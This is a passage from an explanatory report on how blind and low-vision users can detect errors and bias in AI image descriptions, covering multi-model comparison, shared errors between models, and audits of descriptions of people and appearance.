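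Alerts become less useful when they appear too often. Blind raters in the study by Huh and colleagues found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blurry photos repetitive and unnecessary, except when they explained why it could not answer. GPT-4V commented on image quality in 56% of its answers to answerable questions, so people could learn little from these remarks about whether to believe an answer. A totally blind respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey complained of constant messages about poor light in places that should have been bright enough, and suggested that the phone turn on its flashlight instead.

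Alerts could also encourage users to blame themselves, since each one attributes the problem to their photo. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* proposes "blame-aware" alerts that would separate a problem with the photo from a mistake by the model. An app can report that a label is cut off, but reporting the model's mistakes is much harder, because an app that could recognize a mistake could usually correct it or decline to answer.

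A more modest version would tell users when their photo is good. Suppose a man learns that his photo of a can was sharp and showed the whole label. If a friend then tells him the model's answer was wrong, he has a reason to suspect the model rather than the photo, and to remember what kind of can it was. Without the friend's correction, the same message could make him trust a wrong answer of "cola" even more. Researchers would need to test both effects before recommending such a message.

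## Does comparing several descriptions expose errors?

Comparing several descriptions exposes an error when the descriptions disagree about it, but not when they all make the same mistake. Some blind people already informally compare descriptions from different apps. Chen and colleagues built a tool that compares descriptions for them and tested it in 2025 with 15 participants, nine totally blind and six with light perception. Participants pointed out about five times as many doubtful claims with the tool as with a single description. How much comparison helps depends on how often models make the same errors.

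### How the tool combines nine descriptions

The tool sends a photo and a question to three models, three times each. In the study these were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro then breaks the nine descriptions into small claims, such as "a person is wearing a red shirt". It treats "crimson top" as a rewording of that claim and "orange shirt" as a conflicting claim. It joins conflicting versions with "or" and merges everything into one long description, so a user might hear that a coffee table has a marble, glass or wood top.

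The model then condenses this text into a summary of agreements, disagreements and details that only one description mentioned. For one photo of a living room, the agreements included a small table. The descriptions disagreed about the main piece of furniture, which Claude had called a bed and Gemini an armchair or couch. Only Gemini had mentioned a hanging tassel.

Users can also hear how much support each version has, given as a count for each model, a percentage, or a phrase such as "poorly supported". The percentages are easy to misunderstand. "Marble (56%)" means that five of the nine descriptions mentioned marble, not that the table has a 56% chance of being marble.

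The summary leaves some information out because its instructions require the model to give each agreement in one standard form, such as "the shirt is blue" rather than "blue, possibly cyan". This keeps the summary short, but "possibly cyan" may have been the only hint of an error.

### What participants caught

Chen and colleagues chose nine difficult images. Three contained things that models often get wrong, such as a map with a number for every European country. Three were poor photos, including one of a pill bottle, and three came with questions of taste, such as whether a shirt and pants matched. For each image, participants heard one description, a list of all nine descriptions, or the tool's long description and summary together. Each participant used each format three times, for a total of 45 trials per format. Participants said aloud which claims seemed wrong, speculative or a matter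 of opinion.

| | One description | List of nine | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Flagged claims that were wrong | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Flagged claims that the image could not confirm | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Flagged factual claims that were sound | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of factual flags that were right | 18 of 23 (78%) | 69 of 86 (80%) | 91 of 104 (88%) |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

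With several descriptions, justified flags rose from 18 to 91 while unjustified ones rose only from 5 to 13, so participants were not merely complaining more. The share of flags that were justified also rose, from 78% to 88%, but that difference is only about one standard error and could be due to chance.

The 4.9-fold increase in flags does not show that participants detected a larger share of the errors, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. Participants made 0.4 justified flags per image with one description and 2.0 with the tool. If, hypothetically, one description contained two unreliable claims and nine descriptions contained ten different ones between them, participants would have caught 20% in both cases.

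Comparison could help even if the detection rate is the same, because a user who hears descriptions disagree may stop believing an error she would otherwise have accepted. To measure this benefit, researchers could pick one description and count how many of its errors participants catch with and without hearing the other eight.

The tool's advantage over the plain list was smaller, and the difference in total flags was not statistically significant. But nearly all of the extra flags were on claims that were wrong (63 with the tool, 42 with the list). The list's demand on memory probably explains the difference. Thirteen participants found the list too much to process, since a screen reader presents the descriptions one after another and the listener has to remember the earlier ones.

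Participants perceived the descriptions as less reliable with each step from a single description to the tool. Some of that drop was probably justified for these images. One participant considered a single description of a chart about Taylor Swift's lyrics very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although descriptions of that chart had some of the most factual errors in the study.

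But the lower trust may not have been better calibrated. Participants gave one reliability rating per image, so the ratings do not show whether they lost more trust in wrong claims than in right ones. All nine images were also difficult, so the study does not show whether the tool would lower trust just as much on clear photos of ordinary objects. If it did, users would waste time checking accurate descriptions.

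### Disagreement became almost the only test

Of the 24 flags from participants who heard a single description, 13 were about missing details, five were about hedged wording, four were based on experience with such models, and two were for other reasons. Differences between descriptions were the basis for 97 of 101 flags with the list and 112 of 118 with the tool.

Flags for any other reason therefore fell from 24 to 4 with the list and 6 with the tool, although the descriptions still contained vague and hedged statements. Some flags may have had two reasons, and the researchers recorded only the main one. Even so, participants seem to have largely stopped asking whether a claim made sense by itself, which could lead them to miss errors. The blind listener who doubted that a guide dog was a Rottweiler needed only one description and some knowledge of guide dogs. If nine descriptions had all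 mentioned a Rottweiler, someone listening for differences might not have questioned it.

One participant said the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure". That feeling is reasonable only if the models rarely agree on something false.

Participants also treated some omissions as disagreements. The map contained so many numbers that each description covered different ones, and one participant flagged a correct claim about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned the country. Another wanted to know about a chart's axes but was unsure whether to believe the only description that mentioned them. Eight descriptions that omit the axes are hardly evidence against a ninth that includes them, because axes are easy to leave out. An omission is better evidence when the missing item is something most descriptions would mention, such as a dog in a room.

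A detail that only one model mentions can be the most useful one. One participant, who often posts photos online, had a picture whose subject was out of focus, and only one model's description mentioned it. He normally used only ChatGPT and thought he would have missed this. So comparison can fill in omissions, but only if users don't dismiss every unique detail as a hallucination.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

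Suppose a man sends 1,000 photos to three models, and each model is wrong about 100 of them. The table compares two cases. In the first, the models err independently and rarely give the same wrong answer. In the second, all three models give the same wrong answer for 50 photos, and their remaining errors are independent.

| Of 1,000 photos | Independent errors | 50 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three models are right | 729 | 808 |
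| The models disagree | 271 | 142 |
| All three give the same wrong answer | Almost none | 50 |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | Almost 0% | About 6% |

If the errors are independent, the man can safely believe a unanimous answer. If they are not, agreement reduces his risk of believing a wrong answer only from 10% to about 6%, and he can't tell which unanimous answers are wrong. The models also agree more often in the second case (86% of the time instead of 73%), so they seem more dependable even though each is wrong just as often.

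Some disagreements are also false alarms. If the user relies on one of the three models and checks it against the other two, that model is wrong in 50 of the 142 disagreements in the second case. In the other 92, it is right and at least one of the others is wrong.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, calls the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect these errors. In its simplest form, the floor is the product of two probabilities:

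floor = (chance that all *M* models are wrong) × *s*^*M*

Here *s* is the chance that a model, when it is wrong, gives the most common wrong answer. Four models that are all wrong will all give that answer 6% of the time if *s* is 0.5, and 66% of the time if *s* is 0.9.

The value of *s* depends on the photo. It was evidently low for the blurred can of kidney beans, which three models mistook for three different foods. For a can of diet cola with the word "diet" out of frame, *s* is probably close to 1, because "cola" is the obvious guess. Adding a fourth or fifth model would then help very little.

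### How often models make the same mistake

Researchers have measured shared errors mostly on written questions. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models and found that two wrong models often choose the same wrong option. They also analyzed 349 models on a harder set of questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

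*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. When several models failed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but someone who didn't already know the answer could not have told which model to believe.

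In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two written responses was better, and were right 91–93% of the time. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At that rate, two models that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 5% of the items instead of 0.6%. The figure of 50 shared errors in 1,000 photos is therefore plausible, although two wrong judges always agree when there are only two options, whereas two wrong descriptions of a photo can differ.

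In the same tests, frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as different versions of Gemini did. Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open models. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so most of their disagreements with a frontier model would be false alarms. A weaker second app may therefore be a worse check for a blind user, even if its errors are more independent.

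The findings by Kim and by Hossain and their colleagues suggest that comparison may expose a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose the man replaces his three models with ones that are each wrong about 40 photos instead of 100, and all three share 30 of those errors. About 3% of their unanimous answers would be wrong, half the previous rate, but disagreement would expose only ten of his main model's 40 errors. He would be safer overall, mostly because the models were better rather than because he compared them.

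Sometimes models share few errors. Liu gave written problems to four models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the four never all gave the same wrong answer. They all gave the same wrong answer 3% of the time on graduate-level science questions and 14% of the time on a broad test of knowledge. The models' most common answer was right on only 46% of the knowledge questions, so they had many chances to agree on a wrong one. Mathematics problems have far more possible wrong answers than a question about a soda can, which has only a few plausible ones.

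### Shared errors in pictures

The best evidence on pictures comes from *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on three sets of questions about images. Their errors overlapped so much that the 17 models were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the set. Errors were more strongly correlated within a family (0.67) than between families (0.53), but the correlation between families was also high.

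On the largest set, of 20,001 questions, all 17 models were wrong on 1.1%. The best model was wrong on roughly 8%, so for most of its errors, at least one other model had the right answer. But all 17 were right on only 41.6% of the questions. They therefore disagreed on at least 57%, and the best model was right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. A user who consulted all 17 would be warned about most of the best model's errors and would also get many more false alarms.

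Having the 17 models vote did not solve this problem. The vote was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the best model alone. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. Some of the models were weak, and a smaller group of good ones would produce fewer false alarms.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a shared error. The question was how many wheels were in a photo, and the correct answer was six. One small model answered that two wheels were visible, and another that two were visible "on the motorcycle in the foreground". A user who heard both answers in full might wonder what was in the background, but a summary that merged them into "there are two wheels" would remove that clue.

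Models can also fail for the same reason without giving the same answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, could follow one wire among several that never crossed. The best model was right 76.7% of the time. Jumping to a neighboring wire accounted for 40–54% of each model's errors. Someone who asks which socket a cable goes to would hear a disagreement if two models jumped to different wires, but probably not if only one other wire was nearby.

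None of these tests on pictures used photos taken by blind people. Nobody appears to have counted how often a cut-off label or a blurred image leads several models to the same wrong answer.

### Asking the same model again

Chen and colleagues always combined three models with three tries each, so their study cannot show how much the repeated tries contributed. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the effects of repeating tries and combining models separately. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to questions that require a rough numerical estimate. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two tries by the same model and at 0.59 between tries by different models. Averaging 30 tries by one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, whereas the reduction would have been 74–79% if the errors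 had been independent and unbiased.

A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent answers. For *N* answers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With Fortuna and Bertalanič's correlations, one answer from each of three models is equivalent to about 1.38 independent answers. Three answers from each, as in Chen and colleagues' tool, are equivalent to about 1.42, so the six extra answers add only about 0.04. The correlations for image descriptions could well be lower, but a user who hears that nine out of nine descriptions support a claim should not treat them as nine independent confirmations.

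Repeating the question exposes guesses that change from one try to the next, but some errors rarely change. *UHP Detection* (2026) found that InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, sometimes gave hallucinated answers consistently and correct answers inconsistently.

Asking another model is usually a better use of the same effort than asking the same model again. Liu compared two ways of choosing among one model's 12 answers to each of 30 competition problems. The model's most frequent answer was right 36.7% of the time, while the answer that four different models favored was right 56.7% of the time. This was the highest possible score, because none of the 12 answers to the remaining problems was correct. On science questions, the gain was less than three percentage points and could have been due to chance.

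Disagreement between models is informative only if they answer separately. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds, the spread of the answers shrank by 93%, but their shared error stayed almost the same. An app that let several models discuss a photo before replying would therefore hide their disagreements from the user and sound more certain without being more accurate.

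### Asking in different words

Asking about an image in different words can expose errors that come from the way a model writes, such as objects it adds to fill out a long description. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) gives the example of a model that included a dining table and a potted plant in its description of a living room. When the researchers asked whether the image contained a dining table, the model confidently answered no. Answers to short questions about one object tended to be more accurate than long descriptions.

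This suggests that a blind user could quickly check a long description by picking out an important object and asking a yes-or-no question about it. This would probably work best in a new conversation, where the model does not receive its earlier description.

Rewording a question can also change the answer without either answer being wrong. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini "Do they match?" about an outfit, it answered that the clothes didn't really match. When they asked "Do they go well with each other?", it called the clothes a fairly standard casual combination. The question has no definite answer, but a user might conclude that one of the replies was wrong. The researchers kept the wording constant in their study partly to avoid such confusion.

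Different models also disagree more when people do. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a committee of vision-language models trained to mark hallucinated passages in other models' answers. The committee came first in three of the four languages in a competition, and its models tended to disagree about the same passages that human annotators disagreed about. Some disagreements between descriptions are therefore a sign that the question is hard or ambiguous, and a sighted friend might be unsure too.

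### Taking a different photo

Chen and colleagues list different photos as a possible source of variation, but their tool did not use them. Different photos are the only source that adds new evidence about the object, such as a word outside the original frame.

New photos have limits too, because some answers hardly depend on the relevant part of the picture. For *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Genpei Zhang blurred the part of each image that a question was about. The model's output barely changed for 40–97% of the images, depending on the model and question set. The six models, all fairly small, tended to be insensitive to the blur on the same images. In such cases the model may be answering from what is usually true, so a sharper photo of the same label might not change the answer.

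Changing an object's surroundings may help more than retaking the same photo. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their altered pictures of familiar things, the models' counting accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, roughly doubling. The backgrounds had apparently led the models to give the familiar answer. A blind user could try something similar by moving a can away from the other sodas and photographing it on a bare table. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works with ordinary groceries.

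### What people do with a disagreement

A disagreement helps only if the user responds to it well. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 252 online readers in the US and UK, presumably almost all sighted. The readers guessed which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three passages written by ChatGPT and edited by the researchers. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

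Readers nearly always believed passages that agreed with one another. Of the 57 readers whose own guess differed from a single passage, or from several passages that all gave the same answer, 54 changed their minds. Nineteen of the 57 had guessed correctly, and 18 of them gave up the correct answer, so a shared error can mislead even someone who has good reason to doubt it.

Having one of three passages disagree with the other two made readers more likely to keep their own answers, whether or not the majority was right. Of 16 readers who had been right and faced a wrong majority, five kept their answer. Of 38 who had been wrong and faced a correct majority, 11 did, so the rate was about three in ten in both groups.

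Readers also judged the AI less capable when its passages conflicted. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) likewise found that people relied less on inconsistent answers, especially after watching a video that presented language models as machines.

Conflicting passages slightly increased the number of questions readers answered correctly, after Lee and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the share of correct passages. The effect appeared with two passages but not with three. Three may have been too many to keep track of, or readers may have found it too easy to choose the majority answer. One reader felt confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Two may also be a sensible number for someone listening to long image descriptions, although Lee and colleagues tested only one question.

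Counting votes is a poor way to settle a disagreement between descriptions, because the majority may share an error. Disagreement is more useful as a sign of what to check. A participant in Chen and colleagues' study heard that one model had described a pill bottle as square and another as round. He said that if he were holding the bottle, he could feel its shape and would then distrust the model that had gotten it wrong. However, the model that got the shape right may still misread the dose.

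## Can users notice bias and other patterns across many descriptions?

Comparing several descriptions of one photo can expose an error about that photo, but a bias appears only across many photos. Suppose a model tends to describe women doctors as nurses. "A nurse in blue scrubs" sounds plausible every time, so a blind listener has no reason to question it. To notice the tendency, she would have to remember many such descriptions, find out which were wrong, and work out what the wrong ones had in common.

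Blind and low-vision users notice some patterns, mostly in text they can judge without sight and in descriptions of themselves or people they know. But one user probably can't collect enough evidence to detect a moderate bias in descriptions of strangers. The clearest evidence of such biases comes from audits, in which researchers compare thousands of descriptions.

### How many photos it takes

As an invented example, suppose an app mistakes women with short hair for men 20% of the time and women with long hair for men 5% of the time. A blind woman uses it on photos that her friends post. Even if someone told her the truth about every photo, she would need about 75 photos of each kind to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That number comes from a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

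*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of photos of each kind, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates as she perceives them, and *p̄* is their average. In practice she will miss some errors, and that changes the rates she perceives:

| What she catches | Perceived error rate, short hair | Perceived error rate, long hair | Photos of each kind needed |
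|---|---|---|---|
| Every error | 20% | 5% | About 75 |
| Half the errors in both groups | 10% | 2.5% | About 160 |
| Half the errors, but she also rejects 4% of correct descriptions | 13.2% | 6.3% | About 290 |
| An eighth of the errors for short hair, half for long hair | 2.5% | 2.5% | No number is enough |

The third row uses roughly the rates from Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment. The last row is the most troubling, because the app is four times as bad for one group but seems equally good for both.

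Blind users may often miss biased errors because the descriptions sound plausible. For example, a blind user might accept "a man with short hair" because it sounds natural, but ask a friend to check "a man with long hair and a floral dress" because it sounds odd. If the model's errors follow stereotypes that users know, the most biased errors will also be the most believable.

A user who catches errors more often for one group than for another may also perceive a pattern that doesn't exist. If the app were wrong 10% of the time for both groups, and she caught half the errors for one group and an eighth for the other, it would seem to be wrong four times as often for the first group.

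Collecting the photos takes time, too. If only one photo in ten shows a woman with short hair, the user needs about 320 photos if she catches every error and nearly 700 if she catches half. At two photos a day, collecting 700 would take almost a year, and the app may have switched to another model by then. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, 2025) lists constantly changing capabilities among the challenges generative AI poses for blind people.

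An error that happens every time is far easier to find. If an app called four diet colas "cola" and identified four ordinary colas correctly, those eight cans would be enough to show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. But the user would have to know what all eight cans actually contained. Most people don't run significance tests, and may suspect a pattern after two or three errors. Some of those suspicions will be right, but the user can't tell which from so few cases.

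### Patterns that users learn by themselves

Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, found that some blind people deliberately tested chatbots' limits by asking simple questions and then harder ones. Several concluded that the chatbots were weak at mathematics and logic, including finding words with particular letters for an anagram game.

One participant asked ChatGPT for ten sentences in Maori and found grammatical mistakes in two. This small audit worked because he could judge every sentence. But with so few sentences, the result is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

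These patterns concern text, where a blind user can often find the right answer without help, for example by redoing a sum or checking whether a word contains a letter. The same users had much less to go on with images. One participant noticed that Be My AI seemed to assume that short hair meant a boy. Adnin and Das don't report how many photos this was based on or how she knew the truth, so her suspicion is plausible, but the bias wasn't measured.

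Users can also learn the wrong pattern. Most participants believed that chatbots were especially good at factual questions because they thought the tools looked up answers on the internet or in a huge database. Adnin and Das consider this a misconception. Another participant noticed that the tools worked better on some days than others, but couldn't tell what caused the difference.

The bias users noticed was usually bias they already knew from life. Two participants asked ChatGPT for a story about a blind person traveling to a new country, and it called the traveler "courageous" and "resilient". Another asked for a story about a disabled person going on an adventure and got one about a family of adventurers whose disabled member stayed home. A request for a compliment about being old, for a mother's birthday card, produced some negative comments about age. When three participants asked about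 blindness, the answers began with pity, such as "I'm sorry, you're blind."

A single story about a courageous blind traveler could be harmless, but these users recognized the stereotype without having to count cases, because blind people have met it many times before. The evidence was also entirely in the text, so they could have caught the same stereotype if Be My AI had called a blind man in a photo "courageous". If a model tended to leave white canes out of its descriptions, they would have missed it because nothing in the text would have sounded wrong.

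### What people know about descriptions of themselves

The best first-hand evidence on descriptions of people predates today's models. For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 screen-reader users who were Black, Indigenous or other people of color, non-binary or transgender.

 

The researchers approached race, gender and disability from a US perspective. They recruited through leaders of activist groups, so participants probably knew more about AI bias than most users do. Fourteen of the 25 participants were totally blind.

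At the time, Seeing AI sometimes guessed the age and gender of people in photos. One participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, photographed themself out of curiosity. The app called them a happy 35-year-old woman on some tries and a happy 50-year-old man on others. The changing ages and genders were random errors and easy to notice. The app's restriction to two genders was a systematic error, so more photos could not have produced a correct gender. The participant could recognize both problems because they knew their own age and gender.

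Many participants treated these guesses as a party game. One let her child's friends play with the app, and they were delighted when it guessed that they were 16. A game like this is a reasonable way to learn that an app guesses badly, since the players know their own ages. But others, particularly non-binary and transgender participants, found the wrong guesses hurtful.

Participants were most interested in the appearance of people they didn't know, and they had no such check for those descriptions. Nineteen wanted this information when a conversation was about identity, for example to understand whose experience a speaker was drawing on. One Indian woman learned that a coworker was Black only from a remark about pay, and she regretted missing the conversations they might have had earlier.

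Before the interviewer raised the subject, 15 participants mentioned known cases of AI bias, such as misuse by police, unequal medical triage and unfair ranking of job applicants. They had evidently learned about these cases from other people's investigations rather than by comparing descriptions on their own phones.

Six participants favored releasing AI descriptions of race, gender and disability and improving them over time, nine wanted companies to wait until they had dealt with the bias, and ten doubted that AI should describe these things at all. Some participants feared that biased descriptions would spread prejudice among blind people, who would have little reason to check them if the AI was their only source. One pointed out that a description is a blind person's first impression of a photo, so a false description has to be unlearned even after someone corrects it.

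### What audits find in descriptions of people

An audit can find a bias that no listener would notice, because researchers choose the photos and know what is in them. In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photos from Google Images, with equal numbers of men and women from five racial groups in each of seven occupations. They had each model describe every photo 16 times, for a total of 11,200 descriptions per model, and looked for words that appeared disproportionately often for one group.

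The word "doctor" appeared mostly in descriptions of men and "nurse" mostly in descriptions of women, although the set contained 50 women doctors and 50 men doctors. "Muslim" appeared only in descriptions of Middle Eastern people. Race also featured prominently in the models' descriptions of Black and Asian people, but far less often in their descriptions of white people.

The patterns varied between models. The words that set GPT-4o's descriptions of Asian and Black people apart included "laptop" and "braids", but no racial labels. Some of these words probably reflect what was in the photos rather than bias, since Google's photos of different groups may differ in setting and dress. All the models in the audit are now old, so its results show what kinds of bias to look for but not how common they are in late 2026.

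Descriptions that name race unevenly can each be accurate, because the pattern lies in what they omit. For example, a model might describe a white woman as "a woman at a desk" and an Asian woman as "an Asian woman at a desk." But someone who hears hundreds of such descriptions may learn to assume that anyone whose race isn't mentioned is white. Several people interviewed by Bennett and colleagues thought this assumption was already widespread, and one said that other blind people regularly took her for white. A listener who had learned this assumption would be wrong whenever a model left out the race of someone who wasn't white.

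Companies can also omit such details on purpose. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) examines Facebook's decisions about whether its automatic descriptions should mention race, gender and age, and compares them with the practice of museums, whose staff write descriptions by hand. These systematic omissions are the easiest for users to learn about, because the company can explain its policy.

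In *It's Complicated*, 24 of the 25 participants preferred that describers who don't know how a person identifies use concrete details, such as skin tone or hairstyle, rather than labels such as race. Describing everyone this way would remove the uneven labels. But one participant asked what "medium skin tone" is supposed to mean to someone who has never perceived color, and two thought that describers who make assumptions about identity should share them.

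Part of the bias probably comes from training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labeled the people in a huge public collection of captioned web images and found that the collection disproportionately linked men, and people who appeared Black or Middle Eastern, with crime and other negative content. How often words and genders occurred together in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two models trained on such images. One of these models, CLIP, has served as the vision component of many vision-language models. Different apps may therefore share biases that comparing their descriptions would not expose.

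### How mentioning a disability changes a description

A model may describe the same photo differently when told that the person in it might be disabled. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 realistic synthetic images of people, none of which showed a disability. Each model described every image once after a neutral request and once after each of nine requests that mentioned a different type of possible disability.

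In one example, a model given a neutral request described a person working at a computer in a tidy, calm office. When the request mentioned a possible mental health disorder, the model described the person as "withdrawn and tense" and the lighting as a possible sign of emotional strain. On average, mentioning a disability added inferences that the image didn't support in 44% of cases. The rate was 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 94% for the small Gemma-3-4B. GPT-4o's rate was only 3%, but it partly or fully declined to describe the person in 42% of cases.

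These rates may overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers asked the model to consider the disability, which encourages speculation. Another model did the scoring, though people with lived experience of disability checked a sample and largely agreed with its scores. The effect held when the researchers repeated the test, so it was systematic rather than the result of unlucky wording.

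The models speculated more about men than about women, and more about white people than about Black people. Listeners might not expect this bias, and anyone listening for extra speculation about Black women would have been listening for the wrong pattern.

A blind user can test whether an AI describes her differently when she mentions that she is blind. This is one of the few biases she can find without knowing what the photo shows. She can send the same selfie in two new conversations, once with a plain request and once with a mention that she is blind. If only the second answer contains words such as "determined" or "struggling", the mention probably caused them, because the photo was the same. Repeating each request a few times would help rule out chance.

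Prompting can also prevent many of these inferences. When Panda and colleagues added a prompt designed to discourage them, Gemini's rate fell from 41% to 1% and Claude's from 39% to 4%, but Gemma's was still 32%.

### Appearance and "AI mirrors"

Some blind people now use AI to check how they look. Vision Australia (2026) describes "AI mirror" apps that comment on a user's makeup, outfit, hair and face shape, and may offer advice. It welcomes the independence these apps bring, but warns that they are changing how users see themselves and could have negative effects. Researchers are now studying these effects.

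An app like this can go wrong in three ways, and each calls for different evidence:

| Kind of problem | In one description | As a pattern | What could reveal the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | A navy jacket described as black | The app often confuses dark colors | Clothes whose colors the user already knows |
| Omission | No mention of a stain on the collar | The app rarely mentions stains unless asked | Asking about stains directly, or a sighted person's list |
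| Value judgment | "This haircut doesn't flatter your face" | The app prefers one kind of face | Comparing its verdicts on many different people |

The first two problems have right answers, which a friend could supply, but a value judgment has no ground truth in the same sense. A blind woman who is told that a haircut doesn't flatter her can reject the judgment on principle or ask a friend, but she can't look in a mirror and judge for herself, as a sighted woman could.

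A blind woman who uses an app to judge her selfies cannot easily tell whether its standard is skewed, because she hears only its judgments of herself. If it always criticizes her, it could be harsh with everyone, biased against a group she belongs to, such as women with darker skin or facial scars, or right about her, and taking more selfies would not help her tell which.

Blind users can protect themselves to some extent by asking for facts instead of opinions. A friend could confirm the answer to "Is my lipstick outside the line of my lips?", while the answer to "Do I look good?" depends on the model's standard. Rewording a question can also show how little the model's opinion depends on the photo, as it did when Gemini judged an outfit in Chen and colleagues' study.

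### What groups can find that one person cannot

Blind users already share what they know. Participants in *I look at it as the king of knowledge* had learned about AI tools from other blind users, training programs and webinars, as well as by trying them. Shared knowledge also tends to be practical. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of how blind people get help with computer problems, forum contributors often gave exact keystrokes or menu paths, while AI tools often told users to click "the green button", even after the users had said they were blind. This suggests that a forum would be a good place to learn how to work around a known error, but the study did not test whether forum users discover errors in image descriptions.

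Pooling error reports would solve the problem of small numbers. If 200 users each contributed one photo of a woman with short hair and one of a woman with long hair, there would be 200 of each, more than the 160 needed when users catch half the errors. But pooling would not correct for unequal detection. If descriptions of one group have four times the error rate of the other, but users catch an eighth of the errors in the first group and half in the second, the reported rates will be the same however many reports are pooled.

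The evidence on reporting is indirect and not very encouraging. When Adnin and Das did their interviews in early 2024, ChatGPT's button for rating an answer as bad had no label that a screen reader could announce, and many participants didn't know it existed. Some typed corrections into the chat instead, hoping the tool would learn from them. A developer who counted only button presses would have missed those corrections.

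Random checks would be better than reports because they can catch errors that nobody suspected. If every error were known, 75 photos of each kind would be enough in the invented example. An app that already has sighted volunteers could ask users for permission to have a small random sample checked. For gender and race, though, the person in the photo would have to provide the correct answer. Nineteen of the 25 people in *It's Complicated* knew of times when others had misrepresented them, so volunteers' guesses aren't reliable enough to check descriptions against.

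Blind testers could do some parts of an audit as well as anyone. They need only the two texts to judge whether a mention of disability has added pity or speculation. To find factual errors, they would need objects or photos whose contents are known, as in an experiment with planted errors. They could also supply more realistic photos. Both *VisBias* and the disability audit used pictures not taken by blind people, and a model may well rely more on stereotypes when a photo is blurred and contains less information.

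Descriptions of charts need auditing too. In *Playing telephone with generative models*, Elavsky and Bearfield (2025) had a model describe a chart and a new copy of the model draw one from the description alone, then repeated the process three times with two models. The descriptions and redrawn charts showed several kinds of bias, some especially troublesome for blind users. A sighted researcher can compare the first and last charts, but a blind reader usually gets only the first description. Elavsky and Bearfield call this inability to check a model's output "verification disability".

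Audits would help individuals most if auditors published the results as error profiles, listing how often a tool fails at each task and what it typically gets wrong. *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* (2023), in which researchers with and without disabilities studied their own use of AI, supports the need for such profiles. The researchers had to work out for themselves which tool suited which task, and wanted better information. They found AI least useful when checking its output required the same kind of help they had wanted from it.

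Profiles might help, because Adnin and Das cite earlier research in which people performed better with an AI system when they had a good idea of where it failed. That research was not about blind people or image descriptions, so someone would still have to test whether a profile improves detection.

A profile would need to list specific errors, such as "often reads diet cola as cola," so that users know which cans to doubt. An overall figure like "90% accurate" wouldn't help them do that. Each profile would also need a date and the model's name, and apps would have to announce when they switch models. Otherwise, someone who read in an old profile that AI can't transcribe braille might never try a newer model that can.
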